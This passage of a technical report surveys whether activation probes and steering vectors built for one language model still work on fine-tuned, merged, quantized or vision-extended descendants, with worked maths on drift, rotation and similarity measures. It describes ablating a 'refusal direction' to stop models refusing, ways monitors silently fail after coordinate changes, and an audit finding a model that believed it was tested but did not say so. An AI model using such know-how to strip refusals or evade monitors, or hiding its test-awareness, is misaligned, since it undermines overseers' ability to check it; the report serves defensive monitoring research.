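# Moving safety interventions between related models after fine-tuning, merging or multimodal extension

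## Related models and the interventions that act on their activations

Several AI safety tools work on a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing text. Researchers can read some properties of a request from these numbers, and they can edit the numbers to change the model's behaviour. Each tool fits one particular model, but developers keep changing their models by training them further, compressing them, combining them or attaching a module that takes in images. Moving a safety intervention between related models means building a tool on one version and using it on another. Researchers study when the tool still works on the other version and what to do when it does not.

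A company that runs a chat model might want to catch harmful requests. Its engineers collect a thousand prompts, half of them harmful, record the activations that each prompt produces, and fit a probe, a small classifier that separates the two groups. A customer then fine-tunes the model, training it further on the customer's own examples, and deploys it. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and therefore its activations, but the probe stays the same. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, calls the assumption that the probe will still work an "implicit contract" and finds that fine-tuning often breaks it.

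The engineers built the probe on the company's chat model, so that is the donor model, and the customer's version is the recipient model. The recipient is also a descendant of the donor because its training started from the donor's weights.

### Reading and editing activations

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update from it and the vectors of earlier tokens, and adds that update to it. This running total is the residual stream, and its value after a given layer, at a given token, is the activation that most safety tools use. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes one of the smallest of these additions, in which a single neuron multiplies a fixed vector by its own activation and adds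 the product to the stream. A model's width is the number of entries in its residual-stream vector. Among the models compared in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026), width ranges from 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B to 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B.

To find where a model represents harmfulness, one can run harmful and harmless prompts through it and subtract the averages. With $h(x)$ for the activation on prompt $x$, $P$ for the set of harmful prompts and $N$ for the harmless ones, the difference of means is

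$$v = \frac{1}{n_P}\sum_{x \in P} h(x) \; - \; \frac{1}{n_N}\sum_{x \in N} h(x)$$

where $n_P$ and $n_N$ count the prompts in each set. The vector $v$ gives a direction in activation space. Suppose a toy model has width 2, harmful prompts average (4, 1) and harmless ones average (1, 1). Then $v$ is (3, 0), and everything that separates the two averages lies along the first coordinate.

The method assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models represent concepts at least roughly as directions in activation space. This hypothesis may not hold for every concept or layer. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) relies on a weaker claim, that approximately linear structure is common and stable enough for interventions to work in practice.

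A linear probe turns an activation $h(x)$ into a score, $w \cdot h(x) + b$. Training sets the vector $w$ and the number $b$ so that harmful prompts score high and harmless ones low. An operator sets a threshold and acts on every prompt that scores above it. In the toy model, $w = (1, 0)$ and $b = -2.5$ give the average harmful prompt a score of 1.5 and the average harmless prompt a score of −1.5. A probe applied to a running model is also called a monitor.

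Probes differ in which tokens they read. Duan's probes read the last token of the prompt. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tried several designs, including a probe that averages its score over all tokens. That probe missed 99 percent of the cyberattack requests they had hidden in very long prompts, because the harmful part was too small a share of the average.

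Steering uses the same kind of vector to change behaviour. Ostermann and colleagues break it into three steps: choose a concept, compute its vector, and add that vector to the activations at chosen layers while the model generates text. In one early method, the vector is the difference between the activations for contrasting prompts such as "Love" and "Hate". The edit replaces the activation $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is the vector, the size of $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit, and its sign sets the direction. Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so the operator can turn it off.

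Instead of adding a fixed amount, one can delete whatever the activation contains along the direction. Write $\hat{v}$ for $v$ scaled to length 1. Removal by projection then replaces $h$ with

$$h' = h - (\hat{v} \cdot h)\,\hat{v}$$

In the toy model, steering with $\alpha = -1$ moves the average harmful prompt from (4, 1) to (1, 1), where the average harmless prompt started, but it also moves the average harmless prompt to (−2, 1). Projection moves both to (0, 1), so no later layer can separate the two averages. Researchers have used such edits to argue that a single direction controls whether a chat model refuses a request. This report returns to that argument when it discusses the step from base model to assistant.

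A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions from unlabelled activations and represents each activation as a sum of a few of them. Unlike a probe, which tests for a concept its designer chose, the dictionary can reveal many concepts that nobody specified in advance.

A probe works on a recipient model if the information it reads still lies along the direction $w$, but a steering vector works only if the later layers also respond to the change as the donor's did. A model update can therefore disable one without disabling the other.

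### How models come to be related

Most chat models begin as a base model, which developers train to predict text, and become assistants through post-training. That stage usually includes example conversations and reinforcement learning from human feedback. In its classic form, a second model learns from human preferences to score answers, and the language model then trains towards high scores. Further fine-tuning continues from there. Full fine-tuning may move every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weight matrix $W$ alone and trains a small addition to it:

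$$W' = W + BA$$

Here $B$ is a tall, thin matrix and $A$ is a short, wide one. At rank 16, which Duan used, adapting a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix means training 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million, less than one percent as many. An operator can keep the addition separate while the model runs or fold it into $W$ permanently. Papers call the second option "merged LoRA", although it involves only one model and its own adapter.

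Quantization stores a model's weights, and in some schemes its activations, with fewer bits, typically eight or four, so that the model needs fewer computing resources to run. It does not train the model on a new task. In QLoRA, the developer quantizes the base model to four bits and then trains a LoRA adapter on top of it.

Merging proper takes two or more models with a common ancestor and combines their weights into one. If $\theta_0$ stands for all the weights of the ancestor and $\theta_i$ for those of each parent, a common recipe is

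$$\theta = \theta_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i (\theta_i - \theta_0)$$

With two parents and both $\lambda_i$ equal to one half, this is the plain average. The parents need not have been trained on each other's data, and the merged model may never have been trained as a whole.

Developers typically give a language model vision by attaching an image encoder and a small projector that converts the encoder's output into vectors of the language model's width. These vectors enter the sequence alongside the text tokens, and developers often train the language model further so that it learns to use them. Other designs insert new layers between the existing ones, so layer 12 of the donor may no longer correspond to layer 12 of the recipient.

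Sibling models start from the same base model but receive different training. For example, one might be fine-tuned for medicine and the other for code. Neither started from the other, so the difference between them includes the changes from both fine-tuning runs.

| Relation | Width and layer count | Tokenizer | Starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base to post-trained | Same | Same, often with new markers for chat turns | The base model's |
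| Full fine-tuning | Same | Usually the same | The donor's; all may move |
| LoRA | Same | Usually the same | The donor's, plus a low-rank addition |
| Quantization | Same | Same | The donor's, rounded |
| QLoRA | Same | Usually the same | The donor's, rounded, plus a low-rank addition |
| Merging | Same | Same if the parents agree | A mixture of the parents' |
| Added vision module | Same in the language part, unless the design inserts layers | Same for text; images enter as extra vectors | The donor's in the language part |
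| Siblings | Same | Usually the same | A common base |
| Different size, same family | Different | Often the same | Usually none in common |
| Independent training | May coincide | Usually different | None in common |

Duan's definition of an update covers the quantization, LoRA and QLoRA rows. It requires the architecture and tokenizer interface to stay the same, so it is clear that a probe for layer 12 of the original model should be applied to layer 12 of the updated model.

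Interventions are harder to move between models from different families. A probe from Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries, so it cannot be multiplied with an activation from Qwen2.5-3B, which has a different width. With Mistral-7B, the problem is easier to miss. Its width is also 4,096, so the multiplication runs without an error and produces a score. But its developers trained it independently and its residual stream uses different coordinates, so there is no reason to expect the score to mean anything.

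### Direct copies, learned maps and shared anchors

The simplest way to move an intervention is direct copy, which means using the donor's probe or steering vector unchanged in the recipient. This happens by default when a customer fine-tunes a monitored model. A copied probe keeps its threshold, which can fail even if the probe still ranks positive examples above negative ones. Researchers usually evaluate probes by AUC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. If fine-tuning raised every score by the same amount, the AUC would not change, but ordinary requests might start to cross the threshold.

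A learned map translates between the two models' activations. The operator runs the same prompts $x_1, \dots, x_m$ through donor and recipient, which yields pairs of activations $h_D(x_i)$ and $h_R(x_i)$, and looks for the matrix $M$ and the offset $c$ that make

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \lVert M h_D(x_i) + c - h_R(x_i) \rVert^2$$

as small as possible. The prompts need no labels. A steering vector crosses as $Mv$; the offset drops out because $v$ is itself a difference between activations. A probe needs a map in the opposite direction, from recipient to donor, since it has to receive activations in the coordinates it knows. Such maps work across different widths, because $M$ need not be square. Their drawback, as Bakker and Louizos point out, is that every new pair of models needs a map of its own.

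Bakker and Louizos avoid the map by describing each activation through its relation to a fixed set of example inputs, the anchors. Both models process the same anchors $a_1, \dots, a_k$, and each new input $x$ becomes a list of $k$ angles:

$$r(x) = \big(s(h(x), h(a_1)), \dots, s(h(x), h(a_k))\big), \qquad s(u, w) = \arccos \frac{u \cdot w}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert w \rVert}$$

Rotating or uniformly rescaling a model's activation space does not change any of these angles, and the list has the same length whatever the model's width. In their main version, Bakker and Louizos first join the activations from all layers into one long vector, which also means they don't have to choose which layers to match. They used 300 anchors for trivia and mathematics questions and 600 for safety monitoring. The probe has to be trained on the angles from the start, so the method cannot be used to transfer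 an existing ordinary probe. It also does not produce a vector to add to the recipient's residual stream without a further step to convert angles back into activations.

The method transfers surprisingly well between independently trained models, but the results vary by task. On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85 percent of the same-model probe's AUC above chance. For predicting the correct answer to two-choice questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, AUC was 0.962 on the same model and 0.959 on another. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly, AUC fell from 0.891 to 0.725, so the transferred probe kept less than 60 percent of the margin above chance. An operator whose model is a close descendant of the donor has simpler options to try first.

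### Probes in deployed systems

Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed Google's deployment of probes in user-facing versions of Gemini to screen for requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe adds little cost because it uses activations the model already computes, whereas running a second language model on every request could double the cost. The researchers also tested a system in which the probe classifies clear cases and passes uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone, at about one fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars are wide.

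Fitting a probe of this kind takes little computing power, but the other steps involve considerable work. Kramár and colleagues trained theirs on 3,175 examples, including short attack prompts selected and labelled by cybersecurity experts. They trained each design from 100 random starting points and set the threshold on separate data, weighting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. An operator with dozens of customized descendants would rather not repeat all this for each one. The paper's robustness tests do not show whether they must, because the tests vary the prompts (longer, spread over several turns, disguised by jailbreaks) but not the monitored model.

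Demand for such tools is likely to grow. Anthropic's interpretability team worries that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking without writing it down (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey concludes that deploying monitors that inspect activations directly has become more urgent.

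Some newer tools are tied to one model even more closely than a probe is. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that translates activations into plain text. Both halves of the system start as full copies of the model under study, and the researchers then train them on that model's activations. Anthropic used the system in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

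## Why a direction can be copied from one model to its descendant

The case for copying a probe or steering vector unchanged rests on four premises:

1. A direction in the donor's activation space carries the safety property.
2. The descendant starts from the donor's weights and so inherits its coordinates.
3. Training moved the relevant activations little.
4. Later layers still use the direction as before.

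A copied steering vector needs all four premises, while a copied probe can do without the last.

### Whether a direction carries the property

The best-known evidence comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). Arditi, Obeso and colleagues ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each of 13 chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference in mean activations between the two sets at every layer and at each chat-template token after the instruction, then used 32 more prompts of each kind to pick the most effective vector. Projecting that direction out of the activations at every layer and token largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. Adding the vector at a single layer made them refuse harmless ones; Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga.

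Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, object that these two experiments test different things. Addition depends on the vector's length as well as its direction, while projection depends only on the direction. Both edits work, but they argue that neither experiment supports a conclusion as strong as the existence of a single refusal direction. This matters for copying because a model update could leave the direction intact and still make the donor's vector too short or too long.

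Refusal may also be an easy case. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested steering on 40 multiple-choice datasets and two chat models. In several datasets, the vector shifted the model's answers in the wrong direction on almost half of the inputs. Some of the variation came from irrelevant details, such as whether the desired answer was labelled A or B, even though the researchers had balanced the labels when computing the vectors. The researchers suggest that some behaviours may have no linear representation, or may combine several. The same datasets tended to steer well in both models, so a vector's weakness probably depends more on the concept than on the model. An operator should therefore check that a vector works reliably in the donor before blaming the transfer.

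A probe can have a similar fault. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests, but they also flagged 29 to 42 percent of benign prompts that merely sounded harmful. Such a probe could transfer perfectly and still respond partly to whether a request sounds harmful.

### Inherited coordinates

The coordinates of a residual stream are partly arbitrary. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) prove in *SliceGPT* that one can rotate the whole stream without changing the model's output. To do this, one multiplies the token embeddings by a rotation matrix $Q$, so that every vector enters the stream rotated. One then changes each layer's weights so that the layer undoes the rotation when it reads from the stream and applies it again when it writes. The normalization between layers divides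 each vector by its length, which rotation doesn't change. A final change undoes the rotation before the model predicts the next token. The new model gives the same answers as the old one, but a probe copied from the old model reads the wrong direction.

The proof assumes that the developer has folded the normalization's scaling factors into the neighbouring weights. Sweeney (2026) shows in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* that if those factors are left in place, the possible changes are generally limited to reordering the coordinates and flipping their signs. Coordinate 17 in one model might still be the negative of coordinate 203 in another.

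Two models that start from different random weights need not use the same coordinates, even if their widths match and they behave identically. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) proves that, under standard conditions, two models with identical output scores have final-layer activations that differ by an invertible matrix and an offset. A correct translation therefore exists at that layer, but direct copying assumes that this translation is the identity, which nothing guarantees.

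A descendant begins with the donor's coordinates, and training has no step that shuffles them. Sweeney tested this by pairing each coordinate in one model with the coordinate in another whose activations matched best up to sign, choosing the best overall set of pairs. Between Qwen2.5-1.5B and its mathematics version, 96.2 percent of coordinates paired with the same coordinate in the other model, and between the base and instruction-tuned versions, all of them did. The method could also identify a model's parent. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B matched its true parent, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on every coordinate. It matched a coding model from the same base on 91.5 percent and the older Qwen2-1.5B on 0.2 percent.

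Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B both have width 1,536 but come from separate pretraining runs. When Sweeney used one model's activations, unchanged, to predict the other's, the $R^2$ was −0.97. A perfect prediction would score 1, and always predicting the average would score 0. Reordering the coordinates and flipping their signs raised the score to −0.72 at best, a rotation to 0.15 and a less restricted linear map to 0.47. Reordering and sign flips were not enough because the two models also mix information differently across coordinates.

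However, models with a shared origin do not always use the same coordinates. SliceGPT, a compression method, rotates the donor's activations and then deletes the least important coordinates, so the compressed model no longer uses the donor's coordinates. Sweeney deliberately created a mismatch between two fine-tuned siblings. Averaging their original weights gave a model that classified news with 91 percent accuracy. After Sweeney relabelled one sibling's coordinates, without changing its behaviour, the averaged model's accuracy was 27 percent. Anyone who has recorded a relabelling can reverse it exactly, but an operator who receives only the finished weights might not know that it happened.

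### How far training moves the activations

Training methods differ greatly in how much they change a model. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos compared base models with versions trained further by reinforcement learning alone. The two versions' activations for the same prompt had an average cosine of at least 0.9998, and copying a probe changed its AUC by at most 0.002. Distillation, here fine-tuning on text from a stronger reasoning model, changed the activations much more, with average cosines between 0.79 and 0.96. It also rotated the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts by 30 to 35 degrees, yet the AUC of copied probes changed by only about 0.01.

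An average over all activations may hide a large change in the one direction that matters. *SafeTune* (2026), which presents a library of safety repairs, reviews evidence that fine-tuning on ordinary data can make a model comply with more harmful requests. This loss of safety tracks the decay of the refusal direction. In Tsatsos's models, however, distillation rotated the safety direction about as much as 38 control directions built from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt began with "How". Whether training changes the safety direction more than others probably depends on the training data, so an operator cannot infer it from the overall size of the change.

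### Whether later layers still respond

Fine-tuning might change the layers that turn the difference between harmful and harmless prompts into a refusal. A copied steering vector could then stop working even though a copied probe still works. Tsatsos cites Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), who found that how a model computes refusal depends on the post-training method and that some methods create a distinct mechanism.

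The length of the activations can matter too. Transformers normalize an activation before each layer uses it, so if fine-tuning doubled the length of every activation, adding the same small vector would rotate the normalized activation only about half as far.

There is some direct evidence that a steering vector can still work when copied between related models. Sweeney copied a sentiment vector between Qwen2.5-1.5B and its mathematics version. The vector shifted the log-probability margin by 1.18 when copied from the base model to the mathematics model and by 0.94 when copied the other way. Translating the vector with a rotation fitted between the two models raised the first shift to 1.34 but lowered the second to 0.79, so translation had no consistent advantage. The test covered only one concept and one pair of closely related models.

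*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that, within every model tested, the direction that probed a concept best differed from the one that steered it best. When the researchers used learned maps to move directions between models, probes kept most of their performance, but steering vectors lost more of theirs in most pairs. Part of that loss may have come from the maps.

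A direction that works well for a probe may work poorly for steering, partly because a probe can use information that later layers mostly ignore. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to the directions with the largest effect on later computation. Median accuracy fell only from 93.8 to 90.4 percent, while steering with the probes' directions improved substantially. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) similarly found that, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the direction that best separated two classes was not the best one to add. With one probe direction, 98.3 percent of the steered outputs were repetition loops, which made their automatic scores meaningless. Adding a vector can also change more than the intended behavior. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), compliance and factual agreement occupied distinct parts of activation space, but a vector added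 to the residual stream could not change one without the other.

### What a rotation costs

In the earlier toy model, the average harmful prompt scored 1.5 and the average harmless prompt −1.5. Suppose individual prompts scatter around these averages with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, following a normal distribution. The averages are then $d' = 3$ standard deviations apart. The difference between a random harmful score and a random harmless one has mean $d'$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$, so

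$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the donor this gives $\Phi(2.12) = 0.983$. If the true direction in the recipient lies at an angle $\theta$ to the copied probe, the probe picks up only $\cos\theta$ of the separation, and $d'$ falls to $3\cos\theta$.

A copied steering vector of length 1 likewise contributes $\cos\theta$ along the true direction and $\sin\theta$ at right angles to it. To restore the full push along the true direction, the operator must divide the strength by $\cos\theta$, which also increases the unwanted part from $\sin\theta$ to $\tan\theta$.

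| Angle | AUC of copied probe | Strength needed for steering | Unwanted push relative to wanted | True component left after projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.983 | 1.00 | 0 | 0% |
| 20° | 0.977 | 1.06 | 0.36 | 12% |
| 30° | 0.967 | 1.15 | 0.58 | 25% |
| 45° | 0.933 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 60° | 0.856 | 2.00 | 1.73 | 75% |

When the copied direction is 60 degrees from the true one, the probe still ranks most pairs correctly, but the steering vector needs double strength, and its unwanted component is 1.73 times the wanted one. The harm from that component depends on how strongly later layers respond to it. Deleting the copied direction by projection leaves $\sin^2\theta$ of the true component in place, and projection has no strength setting that could be raised to compensate.

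The table assumes equal noise in all directions, which real activations do not have. Suppose the copied probe points only 20 degrees away from the true direction, but towards a nuisance direction in which the noise is five times as large. The average scores still differ by $3\cos 20° = 2.82$, but their standard deviation rises to

$$\sqrt{\cos^2 20° + 25\sin^2 20°} = 1.95$$

Now $d'$ is 1.44 and AUC is about 0.85, slightly worse than after a 60-degree rotation with equal noise.

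A large rotation can also be harmless. If fine-tuning changes the difference between the class averages from (3, 0) to (3, 1.73), the difference rotates by 30 degrees. But a probe with weights (1, 0) doesn't use the second coordinate, so its scores stay the same. Something like this may have happened in Tsatsos's distilled models, where copied probes kept 88 to 98 percent of the separation available to newly trained ones, more than the 82 to 86 percent predicted from the angles alone.

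The same arithmetic shows why copying between unrelated models fails. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±1/64. In the toy model, a probe with that cosine to the correct direction would have an AUC of about 0.51 or 0.49.

Unequal noise can also make the best linear probe and the steering vector point in different directions within one model. Suppose the class averages differ by (3, 3), with a standard deviation of 1 in the first coordinate and 5 in the second. The steering vector is the difference of means, which gives both coordinates equal weight. The best linear probe divides each entry by the noise variance, which gives (3, 0.12), so the second coordinate gets almost no weight. The two directions are 43 degrees apart.

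Even without any rotation, a shift in the scores can make a fixed threshold inaccurate. If fine-tuning adds 2 to every score in the toy model, the AUC stays at 0.983, but a monitor with its threshold at zero flags 69 percent of harmless prompts instead of 7 percent. Raising the threshold by 2 fixes the problem. New prompts can cause a similar problem even when the model hasn't changed. Tsatsos chose thresholds that caught 90 percent of unsafe prompts in one dataset and found that they caught only 19 to 34 percent of toxic prompts in another.

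### Drift and erasure

A copied probe can fail because of drift, meaning that training changed where or how the model represents a feature without removing the information. It can also fail because of erasure, meaning that training removed the information, so no retrained probe can recover it.

To tell them apart, an operator runs labelled prompts through the recipient, trains a new probe on the resulting activations and tests it on held-out prompts. If fine-tuning moved the toy model's separation from the first coordinate to the second, the copied probe would score 0.5 and the retrained one 0.983, so the feature has drifted. If fine-tuning made the two classes' activations indistinguishable, both would score 0.5. One can express the result as the fraction of the loss that retraining recovers:

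$$\frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{retrained}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{copied}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{donor}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{copied}}}$$

A value near 1 indicates drift. In tests after fine-tuning, Duan found a median of 0.981.

A value near 0 does not prove erasure, because the information might have moved to another layer or taken a form that a linear probe cannot detect. Lee and Kondor found such a form on a task that required comparing tokens for agreement, where probes that could multiply pairs of activation entries scored 17 to 20 AUC points higher than linear ones. A high value can also mislead, because the new probe may have learned a different cue, such as alarming vocabulary. A classifier trained on the prompt text alone gives a useful baseline. In Tsatsos's main test, such a classifier reached an AUC of 0.728, compared with 0.878 to 0.931 for the donors' probes.

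A retrained probe does not show whether steering will work. To test steering, the operator can compute a new steering vector from the recipient's own activations and compare it with the copied one. If the new vector works and the copied one does not, the direction has probably moved. If neither works but a retrained probe still detects the property, the later layers have probably stopped responding to it.

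### How probes and steering vectors transform

Suppose fine-tuning changes every activation at some layer in the same way, from $h$ to $h' = Mh + t$, where $M$ is an invertible matrix and $t$ is an offset. Direct copying assumes that $M$ is the identity and $t$ is zero. An operator who knows $M$ and $t$ can correct the donor's tools exactly.

As with a learned map, the steering vector becomes $v' = Mv$ and the offset drops out. A probe has to give every prompt the same score as before, which requires $w' \cdot (Mh + t) + b' = w \cdot h + b$ for every $h$. Matching the terms that contain $h$ gives $M^\top w' = w$, and so

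$$w' = (M^{-1})^\top w, \qquad b' = b - w' \cdot t$$

Probe weights therefore transform by the inverse transpose of $M$.

For example, if the matrix $M = \mathrm{diag}(2, 1)$ doubles the first coordinate, and the steering vector and probe weights are both (1, 1), the steering vector becomes (2, 1), because activations now differ twice as much in the first coordinate. The probe becomes (0.5, 1), because halving that coordinate recovers the old score. The cosine similarity between the two falls from 1 to 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees. Using (2, 1) as the probe would give the original first coordinate four times as much weight as the second.

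If $M$ is a rotation, its inverse equals its transpose, and the two rules give the same result. If $M$ also rescales everything by one factor, the rules still give the same direction but different lengths. Yao and colleagues therefore distinguish two common practices. Comparing a probe with a steering vector by cosine makes sense if the models differ by a rotation and a uniform rescaling. Adding the probe's weights to activations as a steering vector requires a stronger assumption, because the length of the weight vector then matters too.

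Projection uses the same vector twice, once to measure a component and once to subtract it. After a change by $M$, these uses need different vectors:

$$h' \;\longmapsto\; h' - \big((M^{-1})^\top \hat{v} \cdot h'\big)\, M\hat{v}$$

The formula omits the offset $t$, which the operator must subtract first and add back afterwards. No single copied direction can reproduce the donor's projection unless $M$ preserves the relevant angles.

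Researchers have also tried to convert one kind of direction into the other within a single model. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) explains a method by Park and colleagues, who define a "causal inner product", a particular way of measuring angles, to convert a concept's direction among the model's output-token vectors into a direction among its final-layer activations. This choice of geometry is open to dispute because it is defined by making unrelated concepts perpendicular, and Yao and colleagues cite an argument that this can happen in high dimensions whatever the model has learned.

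A sparse autoencoder needs both rules, because its encoder reads features from activations and its decoder writes them back. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) move autoencoders between models of different widths. They fit one map in each direction because a map between different widths has no exact inverse.

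## What similarity measures detect and what they ignore

An operator who knows the matrix that relates two models' activations can translate a probe or steering vector exactly. Usually the operator has only the two models and must find out whether that matrix is close to the identity, close to a rotation, or neither. Similarity measures reduce the comparison to one number, and most of them need no labelled prompts. However, each measure gives the same score to a class of changes, and some of those changes would ruin a copied probe.

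Researchers compute a similarity score by running the same $n$ prompts through the donor and recipient models and recording the activations at one layer and token position. The donor's activations form the rows of a matrix $X$, and the recipient's form the rows of $Y$. Researchers usually subtract each column's average before comparing the matrices. This removes any difference between the models' average activations, so the score cannot detect such a shift even when it would make a monitor's threshold inaccurate.

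### The measures and their invariances

The simplest measure compares one direction at a time. If $v_D$ and $v_R$ are the difference-of-means vectors in donor and recipient, their cosine is

$$\cos(v_D, v_R) = \frac{v_D \cdot v_R}{\lVert v_D \rVert \, \lVert v_R \rVert}$$

The cosine stays the same if either vector gets longer or if both rotate together, but it changes if only the recipient's activations rotate. A cosine near 1 supports copying the direction unchanged, though a steering vector's length or a probe's threshold may still need adjusting. The cosine has to be very close to 1, because in the earlier example with unequal noise, AUC fell from 0.983 to about 0.85 at a cosine of 0.94. Computing $v_R$ also requires labelled prompts, which the other measures do not need.

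Canonical correlation analysis, or CCA, compares whole layers. It looks for a weighted sum of the donor's coordinates and a weighted sum of the recipient's coordinates that correlate as strongly as possible across the prompts. It then looks for further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones:

$$\rho_i = \max_{a_i,\, b_i} \operatorname{corr}(X a_i, Y b_i)$$

The usual summary is the average of the $\rho_i$. Any invertible linear map of either model's activations leaves this average unchanged, because the weights $a_i$ and $b_i$ can be adjusted to compensate. A perfect score therefore shows only that some linear map relates the two models' activations. Probes and steering vectors would then each need their own translation rule.

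*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proves that a measure invariant to invertible linear transformations cannot distinguish between representations whose width is at least the number of examples, provided the examples' representation vectors are linearly independent. With 1,000 prompts and a width of 4,096, every canonical correlation would be 1 even if both representation matrices held random numbers.

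*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) is an earlier refinement of CCA. It first finds each model's principal components, the perpendicular directions along which its activations vary most. It keeps enough components to explain 99 percent of the variance, on the view that the rest are mostly noise, and then applies CCA to the ones it kept. Stretching some directions more than others can change which components are kept, so fewer changes are sure to leave the score unchanged than with CCA. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) lists these as rotation, uniform scaling and offsets.

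Linear CKA (centered kernel alignment) avoids matching coordinates altogether. For each model, one makes a table of the dot products between every pair of prompts' centred activations. These tables are $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$, and CKA is the cosine between them, treating each table as one long vector. An equivalent formula is quicker to compute when there are many prompts:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

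Here $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Rotating all of a model's activations leaves the dot products unchanged, and uniform scaling cancels out, but a general linear map changes the score. Between models of equal width, a CKA of exactly 1 means that a rotation (possibly with a reflection) and a uniform rescaling turn one set of activations into the other.

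Orthogonal Procrustes distance looks for that rotation directly:

$$d(X, Y) = \min_{Q^\top Q = I} \lVert XQ - Y \rVert_F^2 = \lVert X \rVert_F^2 + \lVert Y \rVert_F^2 - 2\lVert X^\top Y \rVert_*$$

The last term uses the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. If one also divides each centred matrix by its overall size, the distance ranges from 0 to 2 and, like CKA, does not change under uniform scaling. The calculation also produces $Q$, which the operator can use to carry a probe or steering vector from one model to the other.

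| Measure | Changes that leave it the same | Transfer that a perfect score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine of two directions | Lengthening either vector; rotating both together | Direct copy of that direction |
| Mean canonical correlation | Any invertible linear map; offsets | Some linear map |
| SVCCA | Rotation, uniform scaling, offsets | A linear map between the high-variance components |
| Linear CKA | Rotation, uniform scaling, offsets | A rotation and a rescaling |
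| Procrustes distance, centred and normalized | Rotation, uniform scaling, offsets | A rotation and a rescaling, with the rotation supplied |

Even uniform scaling can change what a monitor flags. If fine-tuning doubled every activation in the toy model, CKA would be 1 and the copied probe's AUC would still be 0.983. But the probe's offset of −2.5 would be wrong for the new scale, and the monitor would flag 40 percent of harmless prompts instead of 7 percent.

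### A perfect score with the wrong direction

Suppose the recipient's activations are the donor's, rotated by 90 degrees in a plane that contains the safety direction. Then $Y = XQ$, and the recipient's table of dot products is

$$YY^\top = XQQ^\top X^\top = XX^\top$$

The two tables are identical, so CKA is 1, SVCCA and CCA also give perfect scores, and the Procrustes distance is 0. But the safety direction is now at right angles to the donor's, and in the toy model a copied probe would do no better than guessing.

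Comparing each prompt's two activations by cosine might not reveal the problem. If the rotated plane holds 1 percent of an activation's squared length, the activation before and after the rotation has a cosine of 0.99. The two safety directions have a cosine of 0, and only this comparison shows how badly the copy fails.

Ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to rotate a direction this far, but deliberate changes can. Sweeney's relabelling of one sibling's coordinates amounts to a rotation or reflection, so the CKA between that sibling's activations before and after the relabelling would be 1.

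Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021) concluded in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* that one cannot find a usable translation between two networks by maximizing CKA, because every rotation of a good solution has the same CKA and a trained network cannot work with most of those rotations. *No Free Efficiency* (2026), which compares layers within a model, similarly warns that high CKA does not show that one layer is a copy of another.

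### A near-perfect score with the feature gone

Now suppose the donor has two independent features, one with variance 100 and one with variance 1. The recipient keeps the large feature and has unrelated noise of variance 1 in place of the small one. The covariance between the two models is 100 for the large feature and 0 for the small one, which gives

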